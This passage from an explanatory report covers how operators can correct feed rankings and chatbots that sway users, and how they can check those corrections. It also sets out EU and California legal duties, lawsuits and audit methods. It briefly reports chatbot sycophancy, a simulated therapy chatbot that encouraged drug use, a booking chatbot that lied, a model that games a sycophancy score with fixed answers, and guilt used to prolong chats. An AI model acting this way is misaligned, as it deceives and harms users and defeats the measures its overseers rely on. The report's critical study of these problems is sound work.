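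These gains are small for six months of changes to people's feeds. A review that Stray and colleagues cite found that one-off exercises to reduce polarisation moved people 5.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.5 points here. But the effects of a one-off exercise may fade, while a ranking can run indefinitely for every user. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, because creators would have a reason to write more constructively. Creators could also learn to imitate whatever the classifier scores as constructive, so an operator would have to measure the effect rather than assume it.

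### Ranking by approval from opposing groups

Demoting hostile posts requires somebody to define hostility. Bridging-based ranking instead promotes posts that people on both sides of a disagreement approve of, a criterion that *Bridging Systems* (2023) calls diverse approval. If cyclists and drivers rated local posts, for example, it would promote the ones that both groups approved of.

| Post | Cyclists who approve | Drivers who approve | Total | Balance (smaller ÷ larger) | Product of the two shares |
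|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation about the school run | 80 | 4 | **84** | 0.05 | 0.032 |
| Plan for a safer crossing | 36 | 30 | 66 | 0.83 | **0.108** |
| Photo of a parked van | 5 | 5 | 10 | **1.00** | 0.003 |

Ranking by total approval puts the accusation first. Multiplying the two groups' shares puts the crossing first, because a post scores well only if both groups like it. Ranking by balance alone puts the van first, because both groups are equally indifferent to it. Two operators who both say they use bridging could therefore produce very different feeds.

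Twitter has used this bridging method in a narrower role, to choose which user-written notes to attach to misleading posts, in a system now called Community Notes. According to *Birdwatch* (2022), surveys showed that people of differing politics found the chosen notes more helpful than those picked by a method without bridging.

Its effect on beliefs is less certain. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) describes a study in which 497 Americans voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. Another 995 then gave their opinions, read three arguments per topic and answered again. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as gender-neutral bathrooms, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

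The researchers randomly assigned each reader to one of five feeds. A personalised engagement feed showed liberals and conservatives the posts their own side had upvoted most. Another engagement feed showed everyone the posts with the most votes of any kind. The bridging feed selected posts by the balance of upvotes between the two sides. An "intelligence-based" feed showed people posts that the other side had upvoted and their own side had tended to skip, hoping to expose them to inconvenient facts. The fifth feed showed random posts.

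The researchers compared two feeds by repeatedly drawing a group of 100 readers from each and calculating how often the first feed's group did better than the second's. A figure below 50% means that the first feed usually did worse.

| Compared with | Bridging: more agreement on matters of opinion | Intelligence-based: more accurate group forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% |
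| Random posts | 35% | 67% |
| Engagement, same for everyone | 38% | 17% |
| The other alternative feed | 33% | 57% |

Bridging did better than the kind of feed that most platforms use but worse than random posts, possibly because this version ranked by balance alone, which can favour the equivalent of the parked van. The intelligence-based feed did better than random posts but far worse than the unpersonalised engagement feed. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* quotes Burton saying that the intelligence-based feed improved accuracy compared with engagement-based ranking. In the 2024 paper, this is true only when the comparison is with personalised engagement-based ranking.

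All the accuracy results rest on three forecasts. A feed that happened to make people more worried about the climate would look accurate because July 2023 was the hottest on record. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, which summarises the 2026 version of the study, effects varied by topic and neither alternative was always better.

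Readers of the personalised engagement feed rated its posts the most insightful and gave them the most upvotes, but they ended up with less agreement and less accurate beliefs than readers of any other feed. An operator that judged a correction by upvotes would reject every alternative in this experiment.

### Feeds ranked by users' own values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a correction that lets each user decide which values their feed should promote or demote. A language model scores every post from 0 to 6 on the same 19 values that Epstein and colleagues studied. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the feed multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results, and ranks posts by the total. If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, a post about cooking for new parents (caring 5) gets a total of 5, a post about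 a charity auction (caring 4, wealth 3) gets 2.5, and a boast about a sports car (wealth 6) gets −3.

Two experiments on X users tested whether people could tell a re-ranked feed from X's own. In the first, 141 people saw both feeds side by side, with the new one ranked by a value they held strongly, and picked the right feed 76% of the time. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves and picked correctly 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If people either recognised their feed or guessed, they recognised it only about a quarter of the time in the second experiment. People who changed a single slider did better than those who changed several, so an operator that offers 19 sliders may give users less control than it appears to.

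The re-sorted feeds had almost no relation to X's order (an average rank correlation of 0.06), so the sliders do change what people see. It is unknown whether they make anyone better off, because each person used them in a single session and nobody measured beliefs or regret. A user could also turn every value they dislike all the way down, so the paper proposes limiting how far each person's feed can depart from the population's range.

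### Corrections to chatbots

Rolling back to an earlier model is the fastest complete remedy, but it works only if the earlier model doesn't have the same fault. OpenAI's earlier model did have it when the company withdrew its flattering update in April 2025. Any sudden change can also hurt people who have grown attached to a chatbot. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot. When an update made it more distant, this person felt rejected and grieved, despite knowing it was software, and stopped using it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) also reports that users experience such updates as a sudden break in a relationship. These accounts can't show how many people react this way, but they give operators a reason to announce changes and to remove false agreement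 without removing warmth, especially since Cheng and colleagues found that a colder tone did not reduce the effect of being endorsed.

If training rewards agreement, the operator can change the reward by subtracting a penalty for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes this as relatively straightforward if the operator has a reliable way to detect agreement, and derives the smallest correction that would stop training from amplifying the bias. The paper tested the amplification but not the correction.

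A new reward can also worsen the problem it was meant to correct. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) trained a small model with several mixtures of three rewards. One was for answers that proved more common than expected, another for predicting how common answers would be, and the third for being correct. An equal mixture of the first two reduced the sycophancy score by 0.19. The first reward alone raised it by 0.24 under the ordinary prompt. With a prompt that explained the reward, the score fell by 0.24, but accuracy also fell by 0.25. A model can get a low sycophancy score by giving the same answer whatever the user thinks, even if that answer is wrong.

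The fault may also lie outside the reward formula. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recommends auditing the human preferences in the training data, the written criteria that automated judges use, and the memories from which a chatbot learns what each user would like to hear.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured sycophancy in Claude, retrained it on the failures and tested it again. Among roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, a classifier found sycophancy in 9%. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations. People also pushed back more on this topic than on others, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback, compared with 9%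 of those without.

Anthropic wrote artificial relationship problems that contained these kinds of pressure. The model in training gave two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. For the re-test, Anthropic had the new model continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as though the earlier replies were its own. This is demanding because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and rates also fell on other topics.

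Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the fall came from the new training data, because much else changed between the models. The test also used conversations that older models had failed, which may make the new model look better than it is. Grading a fresh random sample of conversations would show whether the rate had fallen from the original 25%.

OpenAI made a broader correction in October 2025. It retrained ChatGPT with help from more than 170 clinicians, routed sensitive conversations to safer models, expanded access to crisis lines and added reminders to take breaks. Replies that broke its guidelines became 65% less common in live conversations about self-harm or severe mental illness, and about 80% less common in those involving emotional reliance. On difficult cases, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer such replies than with the older GPT-4o, a different baseline, so the two sets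 of figures don't measure the same improvement. Because OpenAI made several changes together, nobody outside the company can tell which of them helped. Routing, which OpenAI had announced only the month before in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), is probably the quickest to copy because it needs a classifier and a second model but no retraining.

**Session breaks and reminders.** OpenAI has not reported what its break reminders achieve by themselves. The sleep-reminder campaign increased late-night viewing, which is a reason to test break reminders before relying on them. Some laws require a different reminder, that the chatbot is not human. Researchers quoted by MSUToday (2026) say this idea lacks strong evidence. Many attached users already know they are talking to a chatbot, as the person who grieved for a companion did. University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's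 *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* adds that such reminders could distress people who find it painful that their companion isn't real. This argument is based on related research, not a trial, so an operator should test the timing and wording on consenting users who are not in crisis.

**Referral to people.** Both companies train their chatbots to direct users in danger to helplines, professionals, friends or family. Operators can easily count these referrals, but finding out whether users act on them is much harder. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, but some said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. Advising them to see a therapist does little to help. An operator could randomly vary how the chatbot makes the referral, for example by having it offer to help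 draft a message to a friend, and ask users a week later whether they had spoken to anyone.

### Checking that a correction worked

The operator should first repeat the measure that revealed the harm, with the same wording, classifier and kind of user. A before-and-after comparison will tend to show success even if the correction did nothing. In the earlier monitoring example, chance alone moves the weekly number of flags around an average of 1,664. If staff act after a week with 1,790 flags and nothing has changed, they should expect about 1,664 the next week, an apparent improvement of 7%. The operator can avoid this error by giving users the correction in random order, starting with a tenth of them one week and adding more the next, and comparing those who have it with those still waiting. If the harm is serious enough that nobody should wait, the operator can compare the old and new versions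 on stored conversations.

The operator then needs to check the correction with a measure that wasn't used to design it. Suppose users state 100 wrong opinions and 100 right ones. The old chatbot agrees with 60 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones. One corrected version agrees with 15 of the wrong ones and 93 of the right ones, and another with 15 and 40. A test of only wrong opinions would rate the two corrections as equal, although the second version now disagrees with most opinions, right or wrong.

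Displacement occurs when a correction moves a harm instead of removing it. For example, the booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues retrained stopped lying but began talking people out of booking. The experiment by Stray and colleagues offers another possible example, in which time on X rose while time on Facebook and Reddit fell. Some people may have switched sites, and a company that saw only its own figures could mistake this for greater enthusiasm. An operator should therefore list where a harm could move, such as to other topics, features, languages or products, and measure there too.

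Operators also need to check a correction for side effects. OpenAI tested its notes about users' past signs of risk and found that everyday answers were broadly comparable with and without the notes, and that users had no meaningful preference between the two. These results are useful but incomplete, because users often can't see the most important faults.

Finally, the operator has to keep measuring for months, including after any temporary measure ends. Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt less anger while reading the altered feed, but the emotions they reported after the trial did not differ significantly. The extra warmth towards opponents was still there the day after, but nobody knows whether it lasted a month. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so three months is a sensible minimum. Withdrawing the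 correction from a random group would show whether it has changed the people or only what they see. Either way, the correction won't remove the accounts that people followed because of the old ranker, so the operator may also have to invite users to review whom they follow.

### Whether a correction is just another influence

Critics of these remedies can object that an operator that re-ranks a feed to make people like their opponents more is deliberately trying to change political attitudes, whereas the original influence was accidental. The change may also be hard to notice, since 74% of the participants in the study by Piccardi and colleagues saw no effect on their experience of X. Unlike ordinary users, those participants had agreed to take part in an experiment. A company could also use the same tools to quietly make people warmer towards one party.

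No ranking is neutral, and leaving a feed alone is also a choice, but this doesn't justify any particular correction. A correction is easier to justify when it undoes something the operator did. If a ranker shows people far more hostile posts than they would have seen from the accounts they follow, removing the excess does that. Removing nearly all hostile posts, including those from accounts people chose to follow, goes further and needs a stronger justification, and operators and their critics have offered three.

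One is user choice. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. In another YouGov poll, 51% of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic displays and 30% chronological ones, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. No single feed would suit both groups, so there is good reason to offer several. But many people keep the operator's default. About three quarters of the participants in the X experiment were using the algorithmic feed before it began, well above the share who say they prefer one. User choice also doesn't resolve effects on other people, and users may choose the influence that harms them, as readers who admired the personalised engagement feed might have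 done.

Operators can also publish what a correction promotes and demotes, why, and how it changed users' opinions. Outsiders can then object, and a political aim becomes harder to hide. People told about a writing assistant's bias still shifted towards it, so disclosure does not protect users from the influence itself. It also helps creators game the ranking, as they began to do within days of X releasing its weights. Publishing the aims and measured effects, but not every threshold, would keep most of the benefit.

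The operator can also restrict itself to aims that opposing groups accept. Piccardi and colleagues used a definition of hostility that covers both parties, and found no sign that the effect differed between Democrats and Republicans. Bridging goes further by letting people's votes decide. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that this works at scale for corrections to misinformation, without overt discretion by a platform or government. Requiring agreement between large groups usefully limits an operator's power, but somebody still has to choose the formula and the groups. A feed that bridges cyclists and drivers may leave out the views of people who can neither cycle nor drive. Agreement is also a poor test of truth, because a true but unwelcome post about a small minority could fail to win approval from either side.

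The justification a correction needs depends on what it changes. Few people would object if a chatbot stopped agreeing with a user who believes aircraft are following them, though that user might object at the time. For political feeds, an operator should meet all three conditions by letting people switch the correction off, publishing its aims and effects, and showing the plan to panels from each side before launch. If one side's panel rejects the correction, the operator can still offer it as an option but should not make it the default.

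## Legal duties and outside audits

Operators of large products increasingly have to show outsiders how they look for harmful effects. European Union law requires this of the largest platforms whether or not anyone intended the harm. In the United States, most of the pressure comes from state laws and lawsuits.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties apply to a chatbot only if it counts as such a platform or search engine. Article 34 requires operators to assess "systemic risks" from the design, functioning or use of the service. They must do so every year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include harm to elections and public debate, to children, and to people's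 physical and mental well-being, whether or not anyone intends it.

The other articles of the European Union's act that matter most here cover mitigation, audits, user choice and disclosure.

| Article | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain in its terms and conditions what mainly determines the ranking and how users can change it (this applies to many smaller platforms too) |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as testing and adapting the recommender |
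| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year and, unless the result is positive, set out within a month how it will respond |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and to researchers who study systemic risks |
| 42 | Publish the risk assessment, the measures and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report |

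Every assessment must consider the design of the recommender, according to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The operator must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them to regulators on request.

Profiling means automatically processing personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. A chronological feed of followed accounts would normally meet Article 38, but the operator doesn't have to make it the default. Such a feed also doesn't undo past influence. On X, for example, it would still include accounts that the algorithm had led people to follow.

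Researchers can get data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act in two ways. They can ask the platform directly for public data, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, they apply to the national regulator where the company is based, which vets them and their project. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act* (Marsh, 2024) found that many of the obstacles facing outside researchers were practical rather than conceptual. Researchers were willing to investigate possible cases even though the definition of systemic risk was vague.

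### What published assessments contain

EU regulators have published a first overview of these risks. It covers illegal content, dangerous products, and risks to children and mental well-being, including the addictive nature of social media, according to *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by the Polish regulator UKE. Some entries describe changes in users' behaviour. For example, X reported that people who experience abuse on the platform censor themselves, according to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*.

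The overview relies on data the platforms provided, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*, so it is a weak check on the companies. It nevertheless concludes that the companies generally manage the risks effectively. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that regulators need to examine the platforms' assessments critically and draw on work by academics and civil society groups.

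Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls for consistent and reliable metrics. Without them, a platform can write that it "diversified recommendations to reduce rabbit holes", and nobody can tell whether the change worked. A checkable version might read: "The share of under-18s for whom diet videos made up more than half of a day's viewing fell from 0.8% to 0.5%." An auditor could recalculate those figures, and a regulator could compare them with last year's.

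### Enforcement against recommender design

In 2026 the Commission announced three preliminary findings that are relevant to how feeds influence people. A preliminary finding is an accusation that a company can answer before the Commission decides.

- February, TikTok: the Commission objected to design features such as infinite scroll, which it said could put users into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes TikTok calling the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".
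- July, Instagram and Facebook: the features at issue were infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).
- November, TikTok again: the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes" of videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image.

The November finding is the most relevant to unintended influence. In a press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission says that when someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". Repeated viewing is an imperfect proxy for the system's aim, since a person may watch such videos because they are unwell. The Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess this effect adequately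 and failing to reduce it. TikTok disputes the findings.

An operator can therefore break the law by not checking properly for harm, even if nobody proves that its feed made a particular person ill. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

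### Unintended manipulation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025, and its ban can apply to a company of any size. A system breaches Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or what the act calls "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. These have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the article, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
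3. As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The word "effect" means that an operator can breach the article without wanting to distort anyone's behaviour. According to Recital 29, part of the act's explanatory preamble, the operator need not have intended significant harm either. But the word "purposefully" in the first condition again raises the question of whether manipulation requires intent. On a narrow reading, somebody at the company must have chosen the technique, while a broader reading also covers a system that reliably uses the technique to reach a goal, as the simulated therapy chatbot did when it learned to encourage drug use. The wording gives some support to the broader reading, because the article refers to a system that "deploys" techniques, not a person who does.

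The recital also says that intent to distort behaviour may not be assumed where the distortion comes from outside factors that the operator could not control or reasonably foresee. An operator whose own tests showed that its chatbot uses guilt to keep people talking could hardly rely on this.

The Commission's guidelines help clarify some of the other terms. Subliminal techniques are covert by nature, but the ban still applies if a person knows about them and cannot resist, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory points out, so the courts will have to settle how much purpose "purposefully" requires.

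Article 5(1)(b) may be a greater risk for a careless operator. It bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. According to the summary in Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, this ban has the same "objective or effect" test and the same requirement of likely significant harm, but does not contain the word "purposefully". The sales assistants that pressed hardest on customers short of money could fall under it even if the company had asked only for more sales.

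By contrast, a feed that gradually convinces parents that their town is divided probably breaches neither ban, because it uses no identifiable technique and it would be hard to identify a harmful decision it caused. On a large enough platform, the same effect could still be a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties under the AI Act. They can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories have to analyse each risk, decide in advance what level would be unacceptable, and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

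The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. This definition fits deliberate propaganda better than unintended influence. A writing assistant that nudges millions of people towards its own bias affects a large population without targeting it. An operator could follow the code carefully and still never measure this unintended influence, although the same kind of human study can test for both.

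### Chatbot laws in California

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) defines these chatbots by their capabilities, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over time. The definition is therefore likely to include some general-purpose chatbots, as Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law*.

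The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be children to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

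From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. This number will be hard to interpret unless operators also report how many users they have and when they changed their classifiers.

A second statute, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, replaces the rules for children with much stricter ones. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Operators must either determine each user's age or apply the main protections for children to everyone. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), an operator that admits children must:

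- write a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and justify itself if it relied only on public benchmarks
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks
- by default, turn off memory between conversations and push notifications, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day
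- obtain an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that, although operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

The flattery rule makes a form of sycophancy toward children illegal. It bans praise "disproportionate to the context" without defining the phrase, so operators will need their own definition and a way to measure it. A violation doesn't require intent, but intent raises the maximum penalty from $5,000 to $15,000 per affected child. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could therefore cost up to $500 million.

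### Lawsuits and consumer protection in the United States

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman identified as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial, and both companies appealed in July.

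US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay. The verdict concerns one person and a combination of features, so it doesn't establish how much harm ranking does by itself or how many other users it affects.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, a week into a trial over allegations that it had deliberately addicted children and deceived the public. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta also agreed to cap children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts. A federal judge approved the deal with the 29 states in the trial (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The product changes are binding, but no jury decided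 whether the allegations were true.

The same is true of the next two cases in Los Angeles. A Florida teenager dropped a case against Meta in July after the other companies had settled (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). Snap, Meta, TikTok and YouTube then settled with two more teenagers on confidential terms by early November.

Chatbot makers face similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. The following month, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Such an order collects information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

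Litigation gives companies a reason not to investigate. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial* (Bansal, 2026), the child-safety campaigner Sarah Gardner says Snap settled because it feared what its internal documents would reveal. She is a critic guessing at Snap's motive, but a lawyer might well advise a company to write less down. That advice is short-sighted. The most damaging document is one that records a serious risk but no response, ignorance is a poor defence against a negligence claim, and EU law requires the largest platforms to investigate anyway.

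### How outsiders check an operator

Outsiders can investigate a system with or without the operator's help.

| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How the system responds to a particular behaviour | How many real users get that response, or how it affects them |
| Browser extensions | What volunteers saw on their screens, and the effect of changing it | What people see in phone apps, or what non-volunteers see |
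| Donated data | What individuals watched or wrote over months or years | Anything the company did not record or export |
| Embedded assessors | What staff knew, tested and decided | Effects that the company never measured |

Researchers can create test accounts that differ in only one way. Suppose ten accounts finish every diet video and ten scroll past them. If diet videos make up 40% of the first group's feeds after a week and 5% of the second's, finishing the videos caused the difference. But few real teenagers finish every diet video, so the 40% is not an estimate of what teenagers see. Researchers can make the test more realistic by copying the viewing patterns of volunteers. They can also use accounts that differ in only one way to test chatbots.

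A browser extension can record people's feeds. It can also change them without the platform's permission, as in the re-ranking experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. Gauthier and colleagues' independent study of X did not need an extension. Such experiments can show that a feed changed people's opinions, but not whether the operator knew.

**Donated data.** People in the EU have a legal right to a copy of their personal data, which they can donate to researchers. Chat logs and viewing histories can reveal slow changes that a single session would miss, but a thousand donors are too few to show how common a rare harm is. Conversations also contain private information about other people, so researchers have to remove identifying details before sharing the data.

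**Embedded assessors** are outsiders who work inside the company for a time, with access to unreleased models, internal experiments and staff. They could have checked, for example, whether anyone was running the classifiers that later flagged Allan Brooks's conversations. But they depend on the operator, which may control what they see and publish. Even the formal auditors under Adam's Law may face restrictions on taking notes and copying documents. The operator pays these auditors, though it can't choose one in which it has a financial interest or make payment depend on the result. An embedded assessor should at least have the right to publish a list of requests that the company refused.

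### A usable risk record

The operator needs one record that its own staff, regulators and auditors can all use. Each entry should cover one predicted effect, because a heading such as "mental health risks" is too broad to test. The entry below is an invented example for the local feed whose operator wants to give replies more weight.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Predicted effect | More accusations in the feed, and less trust in neighbours, because angry posts attract replies |
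| Evidence | In a trial with 6,300 survey answers per group, accusations rose from 20% to 29% of local posts seen. Trust fell by 0.01 SD (95% interval: a rise of 0.025 to a fall of 0.045) |
| Owner | The head of feed ranking, by name, who has the authority to stop the release |
| Threshold | At most 25% accusations, and a fall in trust of less than 0.05 SD. Set on 2 October 2026, before the trial |
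| Decision | Blocked on 4 December 2026, because accusations exceeded the limit. Halve the increase in the reply weight and repeat the trial |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if user reports of harassment double |

The evidence field should link to the data, the exact survey wording and the model version, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation. It should also include results that count against the decision. Here, trust stayed within its limit, and a later reader needs to know why the operator still blocked the change.

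If someone overrides a threshold, the decision field should include that person's name and reasons. If the operator accepts a risk because it can't measure the risk well enough, the entry should include the smallest effect the test could have detected.

The Digital Services Act's three-year minimum for keeping records is too short for slow effects, and Adam's Law requires operators to keep audit documents for as long as the chatbot is in use plus five years. An operator subject to both could apply the longer period to all its records except users' private conversations, which it should delete or anonymise sooner unless the law requires it to keep them. Staff should add to entries and never overwrite them, because otherwise a threshold that someone loosened after seeing the results would look like the original.
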